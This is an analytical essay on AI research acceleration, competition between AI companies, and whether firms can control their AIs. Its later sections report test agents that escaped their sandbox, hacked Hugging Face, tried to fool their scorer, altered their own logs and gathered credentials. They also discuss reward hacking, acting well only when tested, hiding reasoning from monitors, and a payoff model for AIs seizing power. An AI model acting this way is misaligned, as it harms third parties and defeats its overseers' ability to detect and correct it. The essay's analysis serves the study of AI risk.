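The closest look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Salvaggio objected that Anthropic had commissioned the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

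METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

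*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Many forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

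In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by looking at each company's public scores separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because of the same training method as OpenAI, about a year later, rather than because AI helped with its research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

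If this explanation is right, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence for a self-reinforcing loop and better evidence for Hanson's view, because a rival would have reproduced one of the decade's most important advances within about a year and then taken the lead. But METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, credited AI help with most of the current acceleration. Anthropic said it had redacted much of that evidence to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors, so it evidently thinks it has secrets they would find useful.

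### OpenAI's sudden improvement in prediction

Another sign of acceleration comes from scores that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. OpenAI tested how well each model predicted text from OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. The score, called loss or log-perplexity, is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

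OpenAI may simply have caught up on work it had put off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up this first stage of training for about two years. The break roughly coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human discoveries and use chips that had accumulated. The scores fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more useful.

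For the same reason, loss is a poor measure of the whole system. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and explained that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader measures of ability show no break like OpenAI's. METR hypothesised on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

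### Can AIs choose the right experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the chip shortage. It was designed to measure research judgement separately from programming skill. On each of eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a model on, the person or AI under test decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt.

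Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best. The human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power to reach the same result, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If the result carried over to a company's real research, replacing its experts with Opus 5.5 would be like keeping the experts and giving them 2.3 times as much computing time.

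This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. The leader would have been about 1.35 times as efficient as a company six months behind on the earlier trend, and would be 4 times as efficient on the new one. But the quality of the AIs' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The AIs have become much quicker at matching experts but only gradually better at surpassing them, and an explosion would eventually require AIs that far surpass experts.

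None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, included a component that was new to the published literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the test doesn't show that people are better at inventing. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to make a real discovery.

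The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which much research lacks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects AI research to be unusually easy to automate because it has many measurable goals, including loss. Cindy Wu replied that most of the work is in finding measures that AIs can pursue without gaming them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version, but it is about what we would expect if Wu is right.

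Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model had given a 51% chance that improvements in research judgement alone would keep speeding up further improvements. With the new trend, the chance rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large experiments at a leading company as in small ones on a single chip.

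METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, a pilot that tested how much a better AI helps human researchers. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, but it illustrates how a company could extend its lead by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Selling the model would speed up its competitors too.

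In July, METR's *Notes* page summarised Thomas Kwa's argument that AI had already more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa's conclusion depends on standard economic assumptions about how much that extra code is worth. *TasteVal* shows that running experiments is a different skill from choosing them, and a company can produce far more code without learning much more from it.

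### How far apart the companies are

The leading companies are close together, and the lead changes hands. On the public scores that nostalgebraist examined, OpenAI overtook everyone after its speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic then caught up and passed it. By November 2026 their best public models were almost level. Hanson would expect this pattern, in which a company leads by a few months and then loses its place.

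Models with public weights, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed close. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best private models by about three months on average. They still seem to be behind. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their trend only to models that were at the frontier when they came out, which excluded three from the Chinese GLM and Kimi families, whose developers usually release their weights.

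If ability doubled once a year, a project would be about 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If ability doubled every month, it would be 8 times as capable. The present gaps are therefore strong evidence against the view that one project already has a decisive lead, but much weaker evidence about how much such gaps would matter during an intelligence explosion.

Part of the lead may also lie in unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, including them helped raise the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is better than any the company sells. Comparing the two companies' loss curves would not show which has the better private model, because the scores depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. For now, outsiders can't measure the gap between private models, which is the gap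 that matters most to the lead premise.

### What rivals can copy or steal

A rival can close a gap by copying the leader's methods. Patel described a study, run with a Princeton student, of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. Rivals need expertise only in machine learning to copy these methods. However, the study couldn't cover the data that companies keep secret, which may give the leader its advantage.

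Theft can be faster. Christiano believes that unsophisticated attackers could recently have stolen most of the work on algorithms at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If they still can, a leader may not keep its secrets for long. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the leader's current AI immediately, though stealing the training methods is more useful for building the next one.

But a thief still needs chips to run what it steals. In the growth model, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips has a tenth of the leader's research effort, even with identical software. Its software then improves at only about a sixteenth of the leader's rate if λ is 1.2, and at a fifth if λ is 0.7. So a single theft closes the software gap only briefly, and a thief with few chips would have to keep stealing. A rival with about as many chips as the leader could stay level after one theft, so theft by another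 giant company or a government is a greater threat to the leader.

Leaks support the firm-based picture by making it harder for one project to get far ahead, but stronger security would remove that check on the leader. Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, since criminals can steal models as easily as competitors can.

### How a lead could last without an explosion

A project might also build a lasting lead through ordinary business. Sytsma (2026) modelled this for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI technology, how widely they use it, and hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, and the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology. Wider use also earns money for more hardware.

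Other forces narrow the gap between the economies. The follower can imitate the leader, and the leader can't put unlimited money to use at once. The outcome depends on which forces are stronger. In a hypothetical example, if the leader's advantages widened the gap by 30% a year and imitation narrowed it by 40%, the gap would disappear over time. If the two figures were swapped, the gap would grow by 10% a year and double in about seven years.

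Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. Early leads faded in some simulations, but in others even modest leads grew into extreme and lasting dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but wasn't necessary, because learning from use and reinvesting profits could produce it without one. The follower did much better by responding early. It could often delay or prevent a lead built on business growth, but intervention generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way.

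A company could come to dominate without any large or sudden advance, which is a problem for Hanson. Thousands of small improvements could be enough if each made the company's product more popular and each new customer helped it improve the product. The simulations compare whole economies, however, and while a government could break up a dominant company at home or force it to share what it had learned, rivals abroad could not.

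The model also assumes that AIs can replace human workers completely and do their work reliably. It leaves out loss of control, so it doesn't estimate the probability of a takeover. Economic dominance may fall well short of the advantage an AI would need to overcome all resistance. But such dominance would be enough to refute the firm-based picture's claim that customers can always turn to a comparable supplier.

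### What would settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil

When Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed these questions with Patel in November 2026, they disagreed mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion was. Erdil put the chance over the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback loop behind such an explosion would continue through many orders of magnitude.

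Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AIs will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he says it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to speed up a great deal after that. Today's AIs need far more data than people do to learn something new, and he expects such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once AIs are doing the research.

Some of their predictions for 2027 won't help decide between them. Patel reports that Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Besiroglu once said that mastering unfamiliar games would help change his mind about how soon AI would automate most work. Erdil now expects something close to that within a year, but his median date for full automation is still 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he would also predict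 success at the games.

OpenAI's loss should be more informative. If the recent drop came from two years of delayed work, it should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AIs are driving the drop, it should continue at the new rate or get faster. If reasoning models caused Anthropic's speed-up, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new pace. A self-reinforcing loop should instead make the line bend upwards again. In *TasteVal*, Kokotajlo's view would gain support if the quality of final results began to double faster and the AIs started to invent their own methods.

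The best test would hold the number of chips fixed. Companies keep adding chips, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from better research. Davidson has asked them to publish the measurements needed to work this out. If efficiency doubled faster and faster with no added chips, λ would have to be larger than β, and Erdil would have to raise his estimate. Kokotajlo would have to lower his if the doublings still slowed down after AIs took over the research.

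Even an intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily give one project a decisive lead. Someone who thinks an explosion is 50% likely, and that it would have a 50% chance of putting one company far ahead, should give only a 25% chance to a company getting far ahead this way. Two companies that automated their research a month apart might stay close enough to compete, while a gap of six months could become too large to close. It therefore matters how many months apart the companies' private models are as each company hands more of its research to AIs.

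## Whether firms can keep their AIs doing what they are paid to do

Two companies a month apart in AI development can keep each other in check only if each still controls its own AIs. Hanson expects firms to control their AIs much as employers manage staff, by watching results and replacing any that cheat. Christiano was less sure, and in spring 2019 the two disagreed about whether economists had already answered the question.

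### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano thought the trouble would start with training AIs on what people can measure, rather than with one malicious AI taking its makers by surprise, as in the usual story. For example, a company can train an AI to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't use this method to train an AI to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can easily score the answer. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

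As AIs get better at hitting targets, the targets become worse measures of what people want. A police department's AIs might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors might end up with advisers who only make them feel that their money is changing the world. People would notice some of this and choose better targets, but eventually choosing targets would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to more AIs trained on targets. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

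Christiano also worried about AIs that want influence. Like the deceptive AIs that Carlsmith later described, they would have a reason to score well in training, so training could favour them without anyone intending it. A company that promoted whichever AIs seemed most honest might only teach them to seem honest. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. He was somewhat reassured that training changes an AI a little at a time, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to fake it. If influence-seeking AIs did spread, he expected them to be useful until they no longer had a reason to behave, which would happen when a war or a serious cyberattack left society unable to recover from many of them failing at once.

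In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they didn't, he thought a takeover might come about a year after people could no longer steer events.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson answered that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents. He suggested that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AIs do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much through what the AIs hide, but they still gain overall. He understood Christiano to predict that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up far worse off, and he knew of nothing in the research to support that.

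Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, when nobody else could do the job, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that agents are harder to manage when they are more intelligent. Economists usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, and the agency rents in their models are still typically modest.

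Hanson asked his readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse, on average, by hiring cleverer managers, and he suspected the child would do better.

### Where an agency rent comes from

An example with invented numbers shows why a cleverer agent may or may not cost more. A firm has a job worth $100 if it succeeds. Careful work costs the agent $10 in effort and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 50% of the time. The firm can see only whether the job succeeded, and the agent has no savings the firm could take as a fine.

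If the firm could watch the agent work, it would pay $10 for careful work. Since it can't, it offers a bonus, *b*, for success. After subtracting $10 for effort, careful work earns the agent 0.9*b* − 10 on average, while careless work earns 0.5*b*. The agent does at least as well by working carefully only if the bonus is $25 or more. At $25, the agent collects $22.50 on average for $10 of effort, and the extra $12.50 is the agency rent. The firm still keeps $67.50 of the $90 that careful work is worth on average.

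In general, if careful work costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and careless work succeeds with probability *q*, the rent is *cq*/(*p* − *q*). The AI's cleverness can change any of these quantities.

| Situation | Bonus needed | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|
| The original job | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| A cleverer agent finds careful work easier, so it costs $2 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Audits catch half of all careless work, and the firm then pays no bonus | $15.38 | $3.85 |
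| A cleverer agent can make careless work look like a success 80% of the time | $100.00 | $80.00 |

In the last case the firm would have to pay $90 on average, the full value of the job. So the firm gains from an agent's intelligence when that intelligence makes honest work cheaper, and loses when it makes bad work harder to recognise. Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't raise the rent, but Christiano fears that AIs will increasingly be able to make bad work pass for good.

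Some of the difficulties Hanson himself lists may be easier to manage with AIs, and others harder. A firm can replace an AI by starting another copy, and it can often read the AI's written reasoning, which it can't do with a human employee. But AIs can produce far more work than anyone has time to check, and copies of one model may coordinate unusually easily.

### What economists' models leave out

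The principal in these models is usually as rational as the agent. When readers asked Hanson for examples in which a principal with limited reasoning hires a perfectly rational agent, he pointed them to a literature search and three papers. In all three, the agent was either less rational than the principal or equally limited. A longer search, which included asking contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal was less rational. Economists have had little reason to study this case because they are usually interested in firms that exploit the mistakes of customers or workers. Their results therefore don't show that people can safely employ AIs much cleverer than themselves.

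Hanson rejected this kind of criticism, arguing that every theory makes assumptions somebody can question, so anyone who thinks AIs are radically different from other agents should have to make the case. That is a good answer to people who dismiss economics altogether, but it is weaker here because the two sides disagree about the very assumption being questioned.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if it can't see what the agent actually does. An employer may not know whether a mechanic replaced a part, but it knows that mechanics sometimes don't. The takeover argument concerns AIs that think of something their makers never considered. A few economists have studied employers who don't know that a worker can improve short-term results by harming later ones, and found, as expected, that the employer is worse off. Some economists think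 we learn little from such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, but Hanson pointed out that this is also true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

#### Can people enforce the contract?

Economists normally assume that courts will enforce whatever the principal and agent agree to. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought Hanson's young monarch was an unfortunate example for this reason. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), he cited Edward V of England, whose "protector" deposed him and probably had him killed, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places with strong institutions, where somebody punishes an agent who goes too far.

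A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only the disasters, and that testing whether a gap in ability makes agents more dangerous would require comparing how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adult ones. The objection is right, so Armstrong's examples can't show that cleverer advisers are more dangerous. But they do show that a principal can lose far more than the cost of an inflated salary when nobody can punish the agent.

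A company can enforce its terms on an AI without a court, by retraining the AI or switching it off. This gives it more power than any employer has over a person. It seems reasonable to assume that the terms will hold while AIs are about as capable as people, or while other loyal AIs help enforce them. Customers will probably also stop using AIs that break their terms, if they find out. The assumption fails in the situation that worries Christiano most, when people can't tell that an AI has broken its terms or can no longer switch it off.

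#### What else could the agent do?

Agents in these models also have an outside option, which is what they would get if they turned the job down. A human worker can look for another employer, so a firm has to offer at least as much as its competitors. An AI can't resign, and its maker can run as many copies as it has chips for. This should keep agency rents low, which is an advantage for the firm.

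The advantage disappears if the AI can take what it wants. Suppose the agent in the example could walk away from the job and try to steal $1,000, and would get nothing if it failed. Careful work is worth $12.50 to the agent after accounting for its effort. If the theft has a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worth $10, so the agent keeps working. At 2%, the attempt is worth $20, and the firm has to raise the bonus or guard the money better. At 10%, it is worth $100, which is more than the firm could afford to offer for the job.

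*AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem*, an online tutorial, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. Monitoring becomes more expensive and less effective as an agent's ability grows, and incentives are no longer enough when the agent's outside options also improve. Whether an AI's options improve depends on how well companies protect everything else it could reach.

#### What happens to the rent afterwards

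Christiano has said that he expects AIs to collect ordinary agency rents, but he is concerned with what they would do with them. An employee who saves up a normal salary, buys a gun and shoots the employer has not collected an unusual rent, and an economist's model of the job would not include the shooting. In Christiano's account, many AIs each gain a little money or influence from their work until together they have more than people do, and some may then use it against people. Hanson had good reason to read the essay differently, since parts of it sound as though people would already be losing heavily on the work itself. But research on the size of agency rents cannot test a claim about how AIs would use them.

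Economics may still be useful to people who share Christiano's worry. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* starts from research by economists and lawyers on contracts that can't specify what each side should do in every case. The rewards that companies use in training have the same limitation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same branch of economics to AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. It argues that AI researchers have recently invented new names for some behaviour that economists had already defined.

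### How long OpenAI took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a fairly direct test of Hanson's expectation that the owners of a valuable AI will notice when it misbehaves.

Some of the owner's staff noticed problems weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages it was not supposed to send, and agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call decided to let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests restarted, but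 the people in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether any of its own data was affected. The alert that led to the inquiry came on 19 July, at least seven weeks after the first signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

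The delay is awkward for Hanson's argument because OpenAI had a strong reason to watch its agents and a way to do it. It already used software that reads an AI's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, but it had not switched this on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also didn't act on the information it had collected.

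OpenAI took more care with the products it sells. When it repeated this kind of test, it found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers if they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. Hanson would expect this, since customers can leave. But customers can't see a company's internal tests, so commercial pressure may be weakest inside the company, which is where the danger begins in takeover stories such as *AI 2027*.

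Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted much as Hanson would predict. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires the reasoning monitors for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. These measures slowed OpenAI in a close race, so the company evidently decided that keeping control was worth the delay.

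The agents also harmed Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private collections of code, according to Axios. How carefully a company watches its AIs in future depends partly on whether the law makes it pay for such harm.

The detection premise depends on whether makers correct bad goals in time. OpenAI acted in time to prevent a catastrophe, largely because its agents weren't yet capable of causing one. A seven-week delay would be much more dangerous with an AI that could use that time to make itself impossible to remove.

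### Test scores or power?

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying why the agents had done it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

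The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, though early reports said they were looking for them. The investigators told Forlini that the agents expected an automated scorer to check whether they had solved each problem honestly, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. The agents also worked on altering the records of their own actions. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

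Platformer reported in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that Cotra told her readers the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far agents have progressed toward a takeover, not the probability of one. She compared the incident with cheating that researchers had already documented, and was struck by how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She thought another jump of the same size might lead agents to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the company's AI development.

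The contrary reading is that the agents were pursuing test scores, not power. OpenAI attributes the attack to the agents' attempts to complete the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The test required the agents to hack, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its products have. The test also gave the agents little reason to stop. Of its 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed came from those 198.

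OpenAI's training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead, and training gave it a high score. In terms of the earlier example, this was like paying bonuses for careless work that looked like success. Similar attempts to look for hidden files or test the limits of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. This resembles the first half of Christiano's essay, in which companies get what they measure, more than the second half, in which AIs seek influence.

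The second half is present to some extent. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own problems and began to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Carlsmith argues that agents will want such things whatever their final goal is. Other agents saw this and refused to join in. But according to Platformer, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did.

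If the agents did care only about their scores, that is good news for the near future, because companies are likely to see more failures like this one before a fatal one, and can learn from them. An AI that wants a high score today has little reason to behave well for years while waiting for an opportunity, and may not care whether people discover the cheating next week. An AI with long-term ambitions would have had good reason to leave Hugging Face alone.

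A wish for high scores could still become dangerous in a more capable AI, which might try to stop people from lowering its score or ending the test. The agents in July had already treated another company's security as an obstacle to a high score. Their conduct supports the goals premise, which requires only that an AI's goals conflict with what its makers want. It supports the seizure premise much less, since nobody has shown that the agents wanted lasting control of anything.

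The three researchers investigating the incident used GPT-5.6 Sol to help them analyse the agents' records, although it was one of the two models involved. Humans alone could hardly have read all 70,000 messages in six days. The researchers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. This problem will get harder. The agents' attempts to alter their records mostly failed, and the researchers had good access to the agents' reasoning, but a future investigation may have neither advantage.

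### Can companies correct the problem?

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Platformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that no company has a robust solution. The goals premise is therefore already true in a weak form, in that every leading company sells AIs that sometimes pursue a score at the expense of what people asked for.

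OpenAI is now trying to correct the training that contributed to the attack. More of its graders check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward agents for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The company is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent told it to.

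Christiano's warning about AIs that learn to seem honest applies to these changes too. If graders penalise one kind of cheating, an AI can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the graders don't recognise. Better grading works like the audits in the agency example. It lowers the rent only if the auditors get better at spotting faked success at least as fast as the agent gets better at faking it.

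Tests have a similar weakness when an AI reasons about how its makers will score it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The agents in July knew they were in a test, but this didn't restrain them. They used their beliefs about the scorer to work out what to fake. An AI that suspected its honesty was being tested could use similar reasoning to behave well until the test ended, and its makers would underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable model will also be better at telling them from real use.

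Companies can also check an AI's written reasoning, which would have helped in July. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but reminded itself that its goal was a solution. When OpenAI later ran its monitors on records of the incident, the monitors were very good at flagging the agents' actions, although OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An AI that kept such thoughts out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

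Some agents refused to join the attack, which is evidence against the strongest form of the goals premise, that training can produce only the appearance of good goals. Some of them called the attack unethical, even though OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and, as far as they knew, joining might have raised their scores. But the agents ran on only two models, so copies with the same training may well have made opposite choices. A firm that employs thousands of copies needs nearly all of them to refuse to take part in such an attack.

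Everyday use gives companies another source of evidence, and Hanson relies on it heavily. Customers give AIs a much wider range of real tasks than any test designer could think of. A company that checks the records of this work may find misconduct that its tests missed. But customers rarely give an AI a realistic chance to escape its maker's control, so even years of good service would provide little evidence about what it would do if it had that chance.

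## Whether AIs would unite against humans or keep trading with them

An AI with a realistic chance of escaping its maker's control might still do better by continuing to work. Hanson expects this to be true of most AIs, for much the same reasons that most people don't rob their neighbours. Whether he is right depends on what the AIs would gain by seizing power, what they would risk, and whether other AIs would join them.

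### Why workers don't rob retirees

In Quillette, Hanson gave the example of working adults, who could kill retirees and take their savings but are held back mainly by the law and the fear of becoming the next target. He was answering people who attribute this restraint to kindness and moral scruples, which AIs might lack. He added that social disapproval also deters robbers. Seizing a whole group's property is hard to organise the first time, but it makes a second seizure easier, and some of the original robbers may be its victims. He noted that even very powerful organisations usually seek broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

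The retiree example makes his case look stronger than it is. Workers expect to grow old, so if they abolish retirees' property rights they abolish their own, but no AI will ever become a human. An AI will become obsolete, though, and might want newer models to respect the property of older ones. That gives it a reason not to set a bad precedent by robbing humans, unless it expects newer AIs to treat robbing humans and robbing AIs as quite different things. Slave owners in the American South maintained that kind of distinction, robbing one group of people for generations without weakening their own property rights.

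Legal punishment needs someone to carry it out. As AIs take over more of the work of police forces and armies, the law will deter AIs only if enough of them are willing to enforce it against the others.

### When seizing everything pays

Suppose that AIs receive a share *s* of the economy's output while they obey the law. Fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of that output. The AIs would win with probability *p* and take everything left, or lose and get nothing. On average, they gain from seizure when

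*p*(1 − *d*) > *s*.

If *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.3, the winners would have 0.7 of the original output, so *p* must exceed 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for seizure to be worthwhile. AIs with an 80% chance of winning would do better to keep trading. But if they had a 95% chance of winning and the conflict destroyed only 5% of output, seizure would give them about 90% of the original output on average, more than the 60% they already receive.

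| AIs' lawful share (*s*) | Fraction destroyed (*d*) | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.4% |

The overthrow premise is that *p* will be close to 1 once AIs are far ahead or acting together. *p* will rise as AIs get better at hacking and run more of the world's infrastructure and weapons. Loyal AIs of similar ability lower it, though they may fight at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project points out in its scenario about rival AIs that misaligned AIs can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, and don't need permission to act. Loyal AIs, however, have human support, which can include most of the world's chips, and don't have to maintain a deception.

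The damage *d* is probably large today, because AIs depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and repair power lines. Robots that can do this work will reduce *d*. A plague that killed most people but left the power stations running would badly harm AIs now, but might do very little harm to self-sufficient AIs.

If the damage from fighting is temporary, the AIs' patience also matters. Suppose fighting cuts output by 30% for ten years, after which the economy fully recovers. AIs that discount the future by 5% a year would value this loss at about 12% of all present and future output. With a lawful share of 0.6, they would need a 68% chance of success, compared with 86% if the damage were permanent. At a discount rate of 1%, they would need only 62%.

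The lawful share *s* is a difficulty for the firm-based model. AIs currently own nothing, and Hanson expects that even if people freed them, competition between easily copied AIs would keep their wages near the cost of running them. Low agency rents are good for the firms that employ AIs, but they leave the AIs with little to lose. The less AIs earn, the more people must rely on *p* staying low or *d* staying high.

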